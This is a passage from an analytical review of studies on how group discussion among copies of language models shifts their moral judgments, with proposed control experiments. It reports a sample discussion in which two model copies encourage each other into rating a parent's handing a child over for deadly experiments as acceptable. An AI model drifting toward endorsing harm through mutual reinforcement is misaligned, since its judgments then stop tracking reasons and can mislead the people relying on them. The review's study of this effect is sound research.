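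Greater decisiveness doesn't fit the result well either. Working alone, the models gave personal dilemmas average ratings between 2.66 and 3.56, below the midpoint of 4. More decisive models should mostly have moved further down, but the ratings rose. A pull towards the middle of the scale fits better. A discussion that brings up points on both sides could lead copies to choose "neither acceptable nor unacceptable" more often, which would look like a shift in favour of the harmful act. The researchers could check this by examining dilemmas that the models had rated above 4 when working alone, since a pull towards the middle would lower those ratings.

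In the sample discussion in the appendix, the ratings moved well past the middle of the scale. A parent in an occupied country must choose which of two children to hand over for deadly experiments, or lose both. The two copies began with ratings of 2 and 3, reached 5 in the second and third rounds, and ended at 6. In their private reflections afterwards, they gave 7 and 6. After the second round, they mostly repeated the same points in nearly the same words, and one copy suggested three times that a higher score might be warranted. One example can't show how typical this was, but the rise looks more like mutual encouragement than a response to new reasons.

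The effect also varied with the type of case. In a separate set of dilemmas about harm through action or inaction, groups of Qwen2.5 rated harmful actions lower than single copies did, and groups of GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 rated harmful inaction lower. Discussion evidently doesn't push every model towards utilitarian verdicts on every kind of case.

### Is it the discussion or the extra turns?

The comparison between groups and single copies can't answer this question. A copy working alone received one prompt and wrote one argument with a rating, while a copy in a group took part in six rounds before writing its reflection. The group copy read far more text, saw its own earlier ratings and had several chances to change them. Tennant and colleagues found that spreading the same two reasons over two messages changed some advice, so extra turns may matter even without a second speaker.

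The prompts differed too. Keshmirian and colleagues told the groups, but not the single copies, to work towards a consensus and to adjust their opinion if the arguments warranted it. The appendix contains only one wording of the main prompts for each condition, so readers cannot tell whether the effect depends on a particular phrase. High ratings always meant "acceptable", so a general drift towards higher numbers could contribute to the effect, although the lack of a clear change on impersonal dilemmas counts against this.

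None of the copies in a group started with an assigned position. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest assigning positions in future work. Wang and Koch did so in a different kind of discussion, where one copy gave a rating, read arguments from three others told to support or oppose it, and then rated the dilemma again.

The probability GPT-4o gave its first rating rose by 13 points when all three arguments supported that rating and fell by 15 when all three opposed it. But the largest rise, 27 points, came when one argument supported it and two opposed it. A discussion can therefore make a model more confident in its first answer even when most of the arguments oppose it. Two smaller models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, lost confidence with each additional opposing argument.

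Qwen-3.7-Max's probability for its first rating rose by 31 percentage points with one supporter and two opponents, but in the experiment with single arguments, its preferred rating already had a probability close to 100%. The probability must have started lower in the discussions, so the rise can't be added to the earlier results.

Four additional conditions would help to explain the shift that Keshmirian and colleagues found:

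| Added condition | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| One copy continues its own argument for six rounds | Extra turns and repeated ratings |
| Copies discuss a non-moral topic, then rate the dilemma | Length and conversational style |
| Copies discuss the dilemma without aiming for consensus | Pressure to agree |
| Copies start from assigned low or high ratings | A pull towards the middle or the top of the scale |

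If one copy continuing its own argument shifted its rating as far as a pair did, the researchers could explain the shift without a second speaker. If the single copy stayed near its first rating while pairs still moved, the exchange between speakers would be the more likely cause. They would then need the other three conditions to tell whether the copies were responding to each other's reasons.
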